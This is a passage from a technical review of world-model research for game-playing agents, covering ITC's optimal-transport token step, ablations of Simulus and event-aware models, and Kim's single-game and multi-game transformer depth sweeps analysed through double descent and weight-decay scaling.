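The next step is to find the combination with the highest total affinity in which every position in the new frame has exactly one source and each old token goes to at most one position. This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to move supplies to where they are needed. The Sinkhorn algorithm approximates the solution by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until their totals satisfy the constraints.

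That answer can contain fractions, such as 0.7 of one token and 0.3 of another, so a last step makes it one-to-one. This step assigns each position the source with the largest fraction. If two positions are assigned the same old token, the one with the larger fraction keeps it and the other is reassigned. The model then copies the assigned old token into each position, or samples from the transformer's probabilities if the position was assigned the "new token" option.

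In the zombie example with c_d = 0.1 and c_w = 0.3, moving the zombie to the left tile scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Moving the left tile's grass into the middle scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and leaving the right tile's grass where it is scores 0.5. The total is 1.8, matched only by the mirror image, with the zombie on the right. If the zombie vanishes, the best total is 1.7, from 0.5 for the grass on each side and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for new grass in the middle. So exactly one zombie survives. The one-use constraint forbids copying the zombie twice, but no constraint forbids it from vanishing, which is sensible because creatures do die or leave the screen.

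The published constants complicate this account because they make copying a token from a neighbouring tile always score worse than sampling a new one. On Craftax-classic, Kim, Sun and colleagues set c_d to 0.6 and c_w to 0.3, so copying scores at most the highest probability minus 0.6, while a new token scores the highest probability minus 0.3. On Atari the constants are 0.05 and 0.01, with the same result. If the solver finds the true optimum, no token ever moves, and the procedure simply keeps the old token in place if its probability is within c_w of the highest and samples a new one if not.

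With those constants, the zombie in the example would always vanish, since both outer tiles would keep their grass. The simpler rule could still help by steadying the large parts of a frame that don't change. But then a few lines of code could replace the transport solver, and the published ablations don't compare the two.

### What the ablations credit to each part

An ablation removes or adds one component at a time to measure its effect. On Craftax-classic, ITC builds on the world model of Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), a transformer with block-wise prediction and a tokenizer that matches each tile to the nearest one in a stored collection. Kim, Sun and colleagues added the transport step and a three-dimensional positional encoding that labels each token with its row, column and time step.

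The grid has 81 tiles, and each time step adds one action token. If the tokens are numbered in a single sequence, a tile is 9 places from the one directly below it and 82 places from the same tile one frame earlier, and the transformer has to learn what those distances mean. With the three-dimensional labels, the tile below is one step away along a single axis, and the same tile one frame earlier is no more than two steps away along any axis.

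The benchmark measures return, which is the reward per episode as a percentage of the maximum, and score, which is the geometric mean of the success rates on 22 achievements and so rewards breadth. After a million steps in the game, the baseline with ITC's training settings had a return of 68.55% and a score of 27.24%. Adding the positional encoding raised these to 71.85% and 33.94%, and then adding the transport step raised them to 72.46% and 35.60%. The positional encoding therefore accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement on each measure.

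That encoding is itself an inductive bias, the borderline case described earlier. A designer who counts it as generic could use it in a plain transformer and keep most of the improvement. The transport step, which is closer to what people usually mean by specialised structure, adds much less.

The transport step may add nothing. Kim, Sun and colleagues call the remaining gap statistically significant, but their standard errors over ten runs do not obviously support this. If the runs are independent, the step's effect is 0.61 ± 0.77 points of return and 1.66 ± 1.43 points of score. With c_d set to 0, 0.3 or 0.8, the model scored below the 33.94% it reached without any transport step. By the argument above, c_d values of 0.6 and 0.8 should produce the same behaviour, yet their scores differ by 2.06 points. Chance variation of that size could explain the whole gain from the transport step.

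A direct test of prediction has a similar weakness. On 10,000 held-out transitions, the share of frames with every token correct rose from 46.9% to 51.1%. The baseline appears to lack both the new positional encoding and the transport step, so the test does not separate their effects. Accuracy also rose about as much on frames with randomly moving creatures (4.5 points) as on frames without them (4.4), although correspondence should matter most for those creatures.

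The method adds little training time. Kim, Sun and colleagues report an increase of 2.8%, though the hours they list, 46.3 and 48.2, imply 4.1%. But the method needs some knowledge of the environment on Craftax-classic and Craftax, where the transport step handles only the centre of the screen. The transformer's own predictions fill the inventory and the edges, where new terrain appears.

On Atari 100k, adding the transport step to Simulus raised the IQM from 0.990 to 1.092 over five runs per game. The mean fell slightly, from 1.645 to 1.616, and the median from 0.982 to 0.978. Scores rose in 15 of the 26 games. James Bond and Kangaroo improved a lot, while Breakout fell by about half, from 148.9 to 75.4. The transport step favours unchanged tokens, which may suit Breakout poorly because the game depends on a small, fast ball, but five runs are too few to tell.

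In all but one game, the Simulus scores in this comparison match those that Cohen and colleagues published, so they probably come from the original paper. When Peng and colleagues reran Simulus with its official code and suggested settings, they got an IQM of 0.913. Rerunning the unmodified agent therefore changed the IQM by 0.077, which is three quarters of the gain attributed to ITC in the table.

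### Gains from exploration, replay and loss design

The largest jump in the table, from the older agents to Simulus, owes little to architecture. Simulus grew out of REM, an earlier agent from the same group with the same type of dynamics model. The IQM rose from 0.673 for REM to 0.990 for Simulus, about three times the gain from the transport step. Cohen and colleagues attribute the rise to three changes: a reward for exploration, a new way of choosing which recordings the model replays, and a different loss for predicting rewards and returns.

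The exploration reward comes from four small prediction networks that share the same dynamics model but train on different parts of each batch. Where they disagree about the next frame, the policy earns a bonus. The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a distribution. Suppose one network is certain that a ghost will turn left and another is certain that it will turn right. Their average is a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each prediction alone has an entropy of 0, so the bonus is 1 bit. If both networks predict a coin toss, the bonus is 0. The policy therefore seeks out situations that the model has not yet learned, and gains nothing from situations that are simply random.

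Simulus selects 30% of each training batch by favoring recordings that the model predicts badly. It predicts rewards and returns as a distribution over 128 ranges of values instead of a single number, which works better for games whose rewards differ greatly in size.

Cohen and colleagues found that removing any of the three additions made the agent worse, and removing the exploration reward hurt most. They tested this on eight Atari games chosen because performance varied a lot on them, so the effects across all 26 games are probably smaller. The exploration reward's benefit is still surprising, because one might expect an agent limited to 100,000 actions to do worse if it used some of them to explore.

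None of the three additions depends on anything specific to Atari. Exploration affects what data the model gets, and replay affects how often it sees them. The loss is part of the inductive bias as defined earlier, but it is generic, and Cohen and colleagues also use it for robot control. A plain transformer could have all three and still count as a generic design. Any remaining gap between that transformer and Simulus would show how much of Simulus's lead comes from its structure, but nobody has published that comparison.

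Freeway is an extreme example of a score that doesn't reflect architecture. The player steers a chicken across a road and earns a point only on reaching the far side, so an agent that moves at random almost never finds the reward. DreamerV3 and STORM score 0.0, while Simulus scores 31.9, above the human score of 29.6. But only in this game, Cohen and colleagues made the Simulus policy choose actions almost without randomness, which keeps the chicken walking in one direction long enough to cross. IRIS used the same adjustment.

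Training settings also affect returns. Dedieu and colleagues' agent reached a return of 67.4% on Craftax-classic, compared with 25.0% for IRIS, although both predict tokens with transformers. The gap is not purely architectural, because their agent's policy trains on both real and imagined play, while the policy in IRIS trains only in imagination. When Kim, Sun and colleagues reran this agent with its original settings, it reached 48.2% after half a million steps. Switching to ITC's training settings raised that to 54.3%, and ITC itself reached 63.1%. The change in settings thus accounts for about 40% of ITC's lead over the original agent at that stage, and ITC's structural additions account for the rest.

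### Event-aware models and other results from 2026

Peng and colleagues assume that what changes on the screen matters more for play than what stays the same, as a moving ball or enemy usually does. Their method keeps a statistical record of each pixel's usual brightness and marks an event wherever the next frame departs from it. The world model must predict both the events and the frame. If more than half the pixels change at once, as when the player enters a new room, training ignores the events for that frame.

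They added this to two quite different agents. EASimulus, the version built on Simulus, has an IQM of 1.004, which is 0.091 above their rerun of Simulus (0.913) and 0.014 above the published Simulus result (0.990). EADream, the version built on DreamerV3, has an IQM of 0.593, against 0.521 for their rerun of DreamerV3.

Some of EADream's gain probably comes from its method of balancing the parts of the training loss rather than from its structure, since DreamerV3 with that method alone reaches 0.561. The event predictor's published layer sizes imply about 20 million parameters, nearly as many as in the rest of the world model. The policy never uses the predictor, so its size may not matter much, but an ablation that removes it removes parameters as well as structure.

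A bigger concern is that Peng and colleagues tuned their settings on six of the benchmark's Atari games, the same six they used in their ablations. On those six, EADream's mean is 2.50 and DreamerV3's is 1.90. On the other 20, the per-game scores give a mean of 0.93 for EADream and 0.92 for DreamerV3. The same pattern appears with Simulus, where event prediction raises the mean from 2.59 to 3.63 on the six tuning games and lowers it from 1.31 to 1.28 on the other 20.

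Event prediction helped a little on most of those 20 games (13 for EASimulus and 14 for EADream), but the headline increase in the mean comes entirely from the games that Peng and colleagues used to choose the settings. Those settings also matter a good deal, since halving or doubling the event threshold cuts EADream's lead over DreamerV3 on the six games from 0.60 to about 0.2.

Other new designs add different kinds of structure. *JEDI* runs diffusion on latents, which takes less compute than DIAMOND's diffusion on pixels, and trains the encoder with the same diffusion objective. It matches or exceeds strong baselines on IQM. It also beat DreamerV3 on three games where each action lasted a random number of frames, which suggests that diffusion handles randomness well. *MHWA* (2026), which combines predictions over several timescales, has 77 million parameters. Its IQM of 0.884 is from a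 different set of 14 games, so it does not belong in the table. The score's 95% confidence interval, from 0.736 to 1.031 over three runs, is nearly three times as wide as ITC's gain on Atari.

### Would the gains survive in a larger model?

The ablations of ITC, Simulus and the event-aware models all use small dynamics networks and hold their size roughly fixed. ITC's transformer on Craftax-classic has 3 layers of width 128, or about 0.6 million parameters by the rule above. The Simulus network that ITC uses on Atari has about 8 million, while Kim's largest transformer has 300 million. The ablations therefore don't show how much structure adds to a large model, which is what the claim that scale can replace structure depends on.

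Scale might replace some components but not others. A larger transformer might learn from the same recordings what the three-dimensional positional labels provide, so the labels would help less. It might also overfit before learning this and need the labels even more.

A constraint like the one in ITC, at least as intended, is less likely to become redundant. A better model could remove uncertainty that comes from not having learned a rule, but if the zombie's next step is truly random, every accurate model will split its probability between tiles. Sampling the tiles separately will then duplicate or lose the zombie, however large the model is. Predicting tokens in order, as IRIS does, is a generic method that would also solve this, so even here the remedy need not be structure that a designer adds for the game.

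Testing whether scale can replace structure would require training small and large models on the same data, each with and without the added structure. If the structure raised the IQM by 0.10 in the small model and by 0.02 in the large one, scale would have replaced most of the structure's benefit. If it raised both by 0.10, scale and structure would improve performance separately. ITC would be convenient to test this way because its transport step requires no change to the transformer, but its published experiments cover only the small models.

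## More parameters, same data: the single-game size sweep

The ablations of specialised designs used small models. Kim instead left out the added structure from the start and made the model larger. For each of the 26 games, Kim trained the same generic transformer at seven depths on the same recording. The results bear on P1, that a generic backbone can represent the dynamics of the games, and on P2, that more parameters lower the held-out error when the data are fixed. Kim interprets the results in terms of double descent.

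### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model gains parameters, its error on held-out data follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the model learns real patterns and rising once it starts to fit chance patterns in the training set. In large neural networks, the error can then fall again. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) randomly made 15% of the training labels wrong, then trained a standard image classifier at different widths for 4,000 passes over the data. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came at the interpolation threshold, the model size at which training error first reaches about zero.

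Their informal explanation is that a network at the threshold can only just fit the training set, so there is effectively one way to do it. Forcing that solution to fit the wrong labels distorts it everywhere. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels and still works reasonably well on new examples.

The number of parameters does not fix the threshold by itself. Longer training lets the same network fit more examples, while noisier labels make the examples harder to fit. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T:

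EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n samples] ≤ ε }

The training procedure T includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training. ε is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. EMC is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly. They hypothesise that extra complexity lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of examples, but can raise it when the two numbers are close. They have no formula for the width of this critical interval, which varies with the data and the training procedure.

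More data can also hurt performance near the threshold, because a larger training set moves the peak towards larger models. In one translation experiment, transformers of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

Wrong labels make the peak higher, though Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues also found peaks on some datasets without them. Early stopping, which ends training when held-out error stops improving, usually removes the peak because the network never reaches zero training error. They found one exception, an image classifier trained on a 100-class dataset.

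### Why regularisation can remove the peak

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, study a linear model with a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients, which is the linear version of weight decay. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, they show that the expected error is a sum over independent directions in the space of inputs, plus unavoidable noise. Each direction contributes

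(b²λ² + σ²γ²) / (γ² + λ)²

where γ² measures how much the training data vary along that direction, σ² is the noise, and b² is the average squared size of the true coefficients.

With b² and σ² set to 1 and no penalty yet, a direction that the data cover well (γ² = 100) contributes an error of 0.01. A direction that the data do not cover at all contributes 1, because the model leaves its coefficient at zero. But a direction that the data barely cover (γ² = 0.01) contributes 100, because the model has just enough information to estimate the coefficient and estimates it almost entirely from noise.

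Such barely covered directions are common only when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples. The data cover every direction well when examples far outnumber parameters, but when parameters far outnumber examples, they cover some directions well and miss the rest completely. The peak in between is the sum of those very large errors.

The best penalty here, λ = 1, cuts the contribution of the barely covered direction from 100 to 0.99 and hardly changes the others. A penalty of 0.0001 cuts it only to 98, so regularisation that is too weak leaves the peak almost unchanged.

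Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove that in a simple family of linear models, expected error never rises with model size if the penalty λ is tuned optimally for each size. They also trained image classifiers of different widths, each with a range of weight decays. With weak or no weight decay, test error showed double descent. With the best weight decay for each width, which differed between widths, test error fell almost steadily as width increased. The guarantee does not extend to every kind of data. They construct a two-dimensional problem, varying the number of examples rather than parameters, in which even the best single penalty gives slightly worse results with two examples than with one.

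Averaging over many networks has a similar effect. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared ordinary training with a method that adds noise to the updates and averages the predictions of the networks produced along the way. Only ordinary training gave a pronounced peak in loss. In one test they made all the labels random, so the best possible prediction was to give each of the ten classes equal probability, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. The averaged predictions stayed near that loss, while a single trained network's loss was about four times as high at the peak. Much of the peak therefore came from relying on one network's confident fit to noise.

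So a rise in held-out error as models grow depends on both model size and the training recipe. To attribute the rise to size, an experimenter has to know that the recipe suited each size.

### One transformer at seven depths

Kim's encoder takes a frame of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and compresses it to a latent of 512 numbers. The transformer can look back over 144 game steps, which is nearly ten seconds of play. Only its number of layers changes:

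| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions, estimated) | 6 | 13 | 25 | 38 | 75 | 151 | 302 |

The estimates use the same rule as before. The model must predict 100,000 latents of 512 numbers each, or about 51 million numbers, so the sweep runs from far fewer parameters than targets to about six times as many. In simple models, the interpolation threshold falls roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of targets. In a transformer it can occur with far fewer parameters, because consecutive Atari frames are so alike that the 51 million numbers hold much less information than the same number of independent values would.

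Kim sets α, the weight of the reward term in the training objective, to 0.00001. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the six reward categories would have a cross-entropy of about 1.8, which would add only 0.000018 to the loss. The loss curves in the sweep therefore in effect measure latent error, and they give almost no information about whether larger models predict rewards better.

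Models of every depth use the same training settings. The learning rate is constant at 0.0001, weight decay is 0.1, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising, is zero. Training runs for a million updates, or about 23,000 passes over the recording, unless early stopping ends it sooner. The main curves are averages over eight runs, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

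Varying only depth is the obvious way to isolate the effect of size, but Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues found that increasing size can appear harmful in this setup.

### What the recordings contain

A PPO policy supplied the data for each game. Kim trained these policies from scratch on the real games for up to 50,000 rounds of 2,048 steps, or about 102 million steps, roughly a thousand times the Atari 100k budget. Each trained policy then played 100,000 steps for the recording. At step i, counting from zero, it took a random action with probability

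p(i) = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5

and otherwise followed what it had learned. A further rule sets the probability to 1 wherever the formula gives more than 0.99, but this affects only the first step.

The schedule looks noisier than it is. The probability is 0.8 at the tenth step, 0.6 at the hundredth, 0.4 at the thousandth and 0.2 at the ten-thousandth, so most of the decline is over when a tenth of the recording is complete. Over N steps, the average of log₁₀(1 + i) is close to log₁₀ N − 1/ln 10. For N = 100,000 this is 5 − 0.434 = 4.566, and the average probability of a random action is

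1 − 4.566 / 5 ≈ 0.087

or about 8,700 random actions in the whole recording. A third of them come in the first 10,000 steps. In the second half, fewer than 3% of actions are random.

The schedule covers the later stages of a game better than it covers recoveries from mistakes. Random play tends to end a game early, so many of the recorded mistakes probably come from the opening stages, and the later stages contain mostly skilled play. The policy samples its actions, which adds some variety, but held-out sequences are still likely to resemble the training sequences closely. Low held-out error is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned a game's rules than it would be on more varied play.

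### Four patterns in 26 games

Kim sorted the games by how held-out loss changed with depth.

| Effect of more layers on held-out loss | Kim's name | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful beyond a moderate depth | Classical | Alien, Amidar, Breakout, Gopher, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Harmful, then helpful again | Canonical | Pong, Q*bert |
| Helpful throughout | Monotonic | Assault, Asterix, Boxing, Chopper Command, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Hero, James Bond, Krull, Private Eye, Road Runner, Up 'n Down |
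| Little effect beyond a small depth | Saturated | Bank Heist, Battlezone, Freeway, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Seaquest |

In Amidar, where the player traces the paths of a grid while avoiding enemies, the models with 8 and 12 layers had the lowest held-out loss. Those with 24, 48 and 96 layers did worse, although they fitted the training data almost perfectly. In Assault, a shooting game, each increase in depth helped. In Freeway, the curves for all depths from 8 to 96 layers nearly overlap.

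Pong's held-out loss fell from 2 layers to 8, rose from 12 to 48, and was lowest at 96. A sweep that ended at 48 layers would have put Pong in the same group as Amidar. Loss on the six games in the harmful group could in principle also fall again beyond 96 layers, but no experiment has tested deeper models.

Averaged over all 26 games, held-out loss fell as depth increased, at least up to 48 layers. But larger models did worse in six of the games, and games with large latent errors count more toward the average, so it is a poor guide to any one game.

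Under Kim's recipe, P2 therefore does not hold for every game, but a mild form of it holds for most. Adding layers improved prediction throughout in 12 games and did no noticeable harm in another six.

The evidence for P1 is encouraging but limited. Kim reports that the 96-layer models reached near-zero training error in every game, so a plain transformer has enough capacity to reproduce two hours of recorded latents. A model could do that by memorising the data, without representing the dynamics. The good held-out predictions are stronger evidence, as is the finding that policies trained inside the best models recovered about three quarters of the expert's score.

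### Why mazes might be harder than scrolling scenes

Kim relates the four patterns to how hard each game is to predict, which is different from how hard it is to play. In Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, the model has to keep track of a maze and several independently moving enemies. If it has not learned where the walls are, its imagined characters will walk through them. In Breakout, a small error in the ball's estimated angle leads to a completely different path after a few bounces, and the ball speeds up when it reaches the upper rows of bricks. Pong has the same kind of bouncing but fewer objects and no bricks to destroy, and Kim gives this as the reason the largest Pong model recovers.

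By contrast, objects in Assault and Hero mostly move in smooth and locally consistent ways, so extra capacity helps the model track them better. Freeway is even simpler. Its cars move at constant speed, so predicting the next frame requires little more than adding a fixed distance to each car's position. In Kung Fu Master, the corridor scrolls steadily and enemies arrive predictably.

The account is plausible for these examples, but Kim fitted it to the curves afterwards, and no independent measure of complexity supports it. It also fits some games badly. Small models are already sufficient for Bank Heist, even though it is a maze game with pursuing police cars and Kim describes it as similar to Alien and Ms. Pac-Man when discussing small visual details. Gopher and Kangaroo are in the harmful group, but neither is a maze game or depends on a bouncing ball, and Kim does not explain them.

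A further problem with the explanation for Breakout is that compounding errors cannot directly cause held-out loss to rise with depth. Errors in the ball's angle compound during imagination, when each prediction builds on the one before, and this could ruin a policy's training. But held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the next latent from a real history, so errors do not carry over from one step to the next.

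Unpredictable events may explain more. Suppose a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man turns left or right with equal probability, and the relevant part of the latent is −1 for left and +1 for right. A small model that cannot distinguish the two cases predicts 0, with a squared error of 1 on both training and held-out data. A large model can memorise each recorded turn from incidental details of the preceding frames, which reduces its training error to 0. Those details don't predict the turn in new sequences, so the large model predicts −1 or +1 and is right half the time. Its held-out error is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2, twice the small model's.

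The game computes a ghost's turn from the internal state of the machine, but the model sees only the frames, so the turn can look random to it. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues argue that double descent would look the same with noise that only appears random to the model, because the effect depends on the mismatch between the data and what the model can easily express. On this reading, the games in the harmful group would be those whose next frame is hardest to determine from the previous ones.

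This account also fits some games poorly, such as Seaquest, where enemies keep arriving from the sides of the screen and extra depth makes little difference. One could test the account by estimating how often nearly identical histories lead to different next frames in each game, then checking whether those estimates predict which of the four groups the game belongs to.

### Are the Amidar models past the threshold?

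Kim explains the Amidar result by saying that even the 96-layer model has not passed the interpolation threshold, because the game's complexity exceeds the model's capacity relative to the data. But Kim reports that training loss on Amidar was effectively zero from 4 layers upwards. The interpolation threshold is usually defined as the point where training error first reaches about zero, so every Amidar model except perhaps the smallest is already past it. Kim uses that definition elsewhere in the paper, when describing which versions of a model trained on all 26 games have enough capacity to reach the threshold.

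Effective model complexity (EMC) leads to the same conclusion. A procedure that fits the whole training set almost perfectly has an EMC at least as large as that set. If the 4-layer model can fit the training set that well, lack of capacity cannot be holding back a model with 24 times as many layers.

The label matters because it changes what to expect from a still larger model. If Amidar's models had yet to reach the threshold, a larger one might pass it and improve, as Pong's did. If they passed it at 4 layers and kept getting worse from 12 layers to 96, further scaling is much less likely to help.

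The forecast of a second descent could still be correct. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues predict improvement only when EMC is sufficiently larger than the number of examples, and the critical interval could be very wide for Amidar. Whether training loss counts as "near zero" also depends on the tolerance, and a loss that looks like zero on a graph may still fall slightly as models grow. But these possibilities make the hypothesis hard to refute, and neither gives a reason to expect recovery at any particular size.

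An interpolation peak is also a less natural explanation because the jump in loss persists under early stopping. In a follow-up experiment, Kim compared Amidar models at the lowest validation loss each reached during training, and the loss still jumped between 12 and 24 layers. A model at that point may not have fully fitted its training data, which is why early stopping usually removes double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper, suggests that double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers for the same reason.

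Passing the threshold does not guarantee improvement either. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small sets of face photographs. Like Kim's transformer, these models learn by minimising a squared error. Each photograph appeared with many different samples of noise, which pushed the interpolation peak to very large models. Test loss began to rise much earlier, when the number of parameters was comparable to the number of photographs. It fell again after the peak, but levelled off above its earlier minimum.

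The second descent was incomplete because training drew the larger networks towards a solution that reproduced the training photographs, which improved the objective on those photographs but worsened it on new ones. Kim's transformer predicts latents rather than removing noise from images, so the result may not transfer. It does show that the test error of a model trained with squared error can rise, peak and fall without returning to its earlier low. In the denoising experiments, early stopping removed both the peak and the high plateau, and the largest networks then did best.

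Kim rules out a different explanation, that the deepest transformers are too hard to train, because their training error is near zero. That error shows that the models fit the data, but of the many solutions that fit, training could still have reached a poor one, and the learning rate and regularisation influence which one it reaches. Ordinary overfitting under a recipe that suits some depths better than others would produce the Amidar curve without double descent.

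### One weight decay for all depths

Research on language models with limited text gives an idea of how much the recipe could matter. Kim and colleagues, the language-model group whose results came up earlier, found that larger models improved steadily once each size had its own settings. The settings changed a good deal with size:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
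|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

Kim and colleagues also tried a shortcut that more closely resembles the Atari sweep. They found the best weight decay for the smallest model, 0.8, and used it at every size, tuning only the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew. The weight decay had been chosen carefully and was eight times the customary value, so the trouble came from keeping it fixed across sizes.

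Xu and colleagues found a similar effect with half as much text from the same collection. Their 257-million-parameter model, trained on 100 million tokens, had a validation loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, and 3.42 after they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together. They then took part of the training signal from text with random words hidden, which makes memorising harder. This lowered the loss further, by about 0.006 for their smallest model and about 0.03 for their largest, which had the most spare capacity.

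In the same paper, Xu and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, do better than ordinary next-word models when text is scarce. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the next-word model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true loss, so these results do not show that the next-word model is better, but the diffusion model's apparent advantage had largely disappeared. Much of that advantage had come from comparing it with a badly regularised next-word model. A generic world model with the wrong weight decay could look worse than a specialised one for the same reason.

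*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) quantifies overfitting by adding a penalty term to the usual formula for loss. The term grows as a model repeats its data. Raising weight decay to 1.0 cut the term's coefficient by about 70%.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, went on to estimate how weight decay should change with scale. They searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of data, model size and number of passes, and fitted the formula

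best weight decay = 108 · U^(−0.870) · N^(0.398) · R^(0.660)

where U is the number of distinct tokens, N the number of parameters and R the number of passes. Larger models, smaller datasets and more repetition all call for stronger weight decay. Recipes that ignored this had a peculiar flaw: beyond a moderate budget, the formulas fitted to them predicted that the best achievable loss would rise as researchers spent more computing power. With settings adjusted for scale and several models averaged together, the loss kept falling.

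Kim's transformers grow by a factor of 48, from 2 layers to 96. If the same exponent applied to them, the best weight decay would be 48^0.398, or about 4.7, times higher for the largest model than for the smallest, so a value that suited the smallest would be too weak for the largest. The exponent comes from experiments on text with a different optimiser, so this figure only illustrates how large the mismatch could be.

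A weight decay of 0.1 was not necessarily too weak for Atari. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) explains that the optimiser multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the same setting has different effects in different experiments. In Kim's Atari sweep the product is 0.00001, so each update shrinks every weight by 0.001%. For the largest language model of Kim and colleagues, the product was up to 0.0032, or 320 times as much per update. But the Atari models trained for at least 100,000 updates, and possibly a million. Over 100,000 updates, weight decay alone would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight to 37% of its size. The settings therefore don't make it obvious which experiment had stronger regularisation overall. The language-model results are better evidence that the best weight decay changes with model size than that any particular value is right for Atari.

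Another difference is that Kim's models grew only in depth, while the language models grew in width and mostly in depth as well. A 96-layer transformer of width 512 is unusually deep and narrow, and it might need a different learning rate from a shallow one even with perfect regularisation, but Kim's sweep used the same learning rate throughout.

The sweep cannot separate two possible explanations for P2's failure in six games. Two hours of play may be too little for a large transformer to learn those games, whatever its settings, or the larger models may have needed stronger regularisation than they got. The distinction matters for whether architectural inductive biases can be replaced, because tuning weight decay requires no knowledge of Atari. Using a different weight decay at each depth would keep the design generic, although its gains would come from more than scale alone.

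A modest experiment could largely separate these explanations. It would retrain the Amidar, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man models at, say, 8, 24 and 96 layers with several weight decays and learning rates, choose the best settings for each depth on validation data, and compare the results on separate test data. If the 96-layer models then matched or beat the 8-layer ones, Kim's "bigger models hurt" would be a finding about the training recipe. If they still did worse, it would be much stronger evidence that scale cannot make up for scarce data in those games. In Kim's experiments, the effect of size was also steadier when models trained on many games at once, which is consistent with too little regularisation in the single-game models.

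### What the encoder brought in

The transformers in the sweep shared an encoder trained on all 26 games with a loss based on VGG16, so each one relied indirectly on data from outside its own game. The encoder was trained on about 26 times as many Atari frames as any one transformer, and its loss also drew on what VGG16 had learned about images.

The help from VGG16 probably matters most for small objects. The reconstructions Kim shows keep the dots in Alien, the exact pattern of missing bricks in Breakout, and the subtle differences between objects to collect and objects to avoid in Asterix. The sweep therefore measures the value of a larger dynamics model when a good encoder is already available. It does not test whether an encoder trained without VGG16 on 100,000 frames of a single game would preserve the same details, or whether making that encoder larger would help.

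## Training one model on many games, and borrowing data from elsewhere

In six games, Kim's single-game models got worse as they grew, perhaps because two hours of play is too little for a large transformer. Atari 100k doesn't allow more play of the same game, but a researcher can train one model on many games, so that the model of Amidar also learns from Pong and Assault. Pooling recordings requires no knowledge of how any game works, so the design stays generic, but it changes the data, whereas testing scale alone means keeping the data fixed.

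### One transformer for 26 games

Kim pooled the recordings of all 26 games, a total of 2.6 million transitions (single steps of play), and trained transformers of five sizes on the combined data. The parameter counts below are estimates from the same rule as before.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Parameters per transition | Fits the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 25 million | 10 | No |
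| 8 | 1,024 | 101 million | 39 | No |
| 4 | 2,048 | 201 million | 77 | Yes |
| 8 | 2,048 | 403 million | 155 | Yes |
| 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 465 | Yes |

Kim found that, among the three models that could fit the data, increasing model size never raised held-out loss on any game. The loss kept falling or levelled off, even in Alien, Amidar and Pong, where single-game models had got worse with size over part of the range.

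Three sizes is a small sample for such a general claim. If the single-game sweep had included only three of its seven depths, it could easily have missed the rise in Pong's loss.

The range of model sizes is a bigger problem. In the single-game sweep, Amidar's loss jumped at 24 layers, or about 750 parameters per transition. The largest unified model has 465, so the unified sweep ends before the ratio at which Amidar's loss jumped. Reaching 750 would take about 2 billion parameters, and matching the ratio of the 96-layer single-game models would take nearly 8 billion. Parameters per transition is a crude measure, and Pong's loss had already begun to rise at 12 layers. But the simplest explanation of the result is that the dataset grew 26-fold while the largest model grew only fourfold.

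The three large unified models are also four times as wide as the single-game ones, and Kim trained no single-game model at that width, so some of the stability could come from using a wide network instead of a very deep, narrow one.

Kim also compared unified and single-game models of the same size, 24 layers at width 512, on four games, and the single-game model had the lower loss on all four. Kim calls this negative transfer, meaning that training on other tasks made the model worse at a given task. But the unified model may just be too small. It has about 29 parameters per transition, fewer per transition than the 101-million-parameter model that could not fit its training data.

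A better test would compare the 1.2-billion-parameter model with the best single-game model for each game. Both predict the same latents, so their losses are comparable. Kim concludes overall that the single-game models still have the lowest losses. If so, pooling games makes it safer to choose a large model, but for Amidar an 8-layer model with 25 million parameters still predicts better. Kim trained policies only inside single-game models, so the experiments don't show how well an agent would play after training in the unified model.

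### Replacing half of Amidar's frames

Kim ran a smaller test to separate the effect of data variety from that of data quantity, which the unified experiment cannot do. Each training set had 100,000 frames, either all from Amidar or half from Amidar and half from another game. For each set, Kim trained models with 2 to 96 layers, four times each, and recorded the lowest validation loss each one reached.

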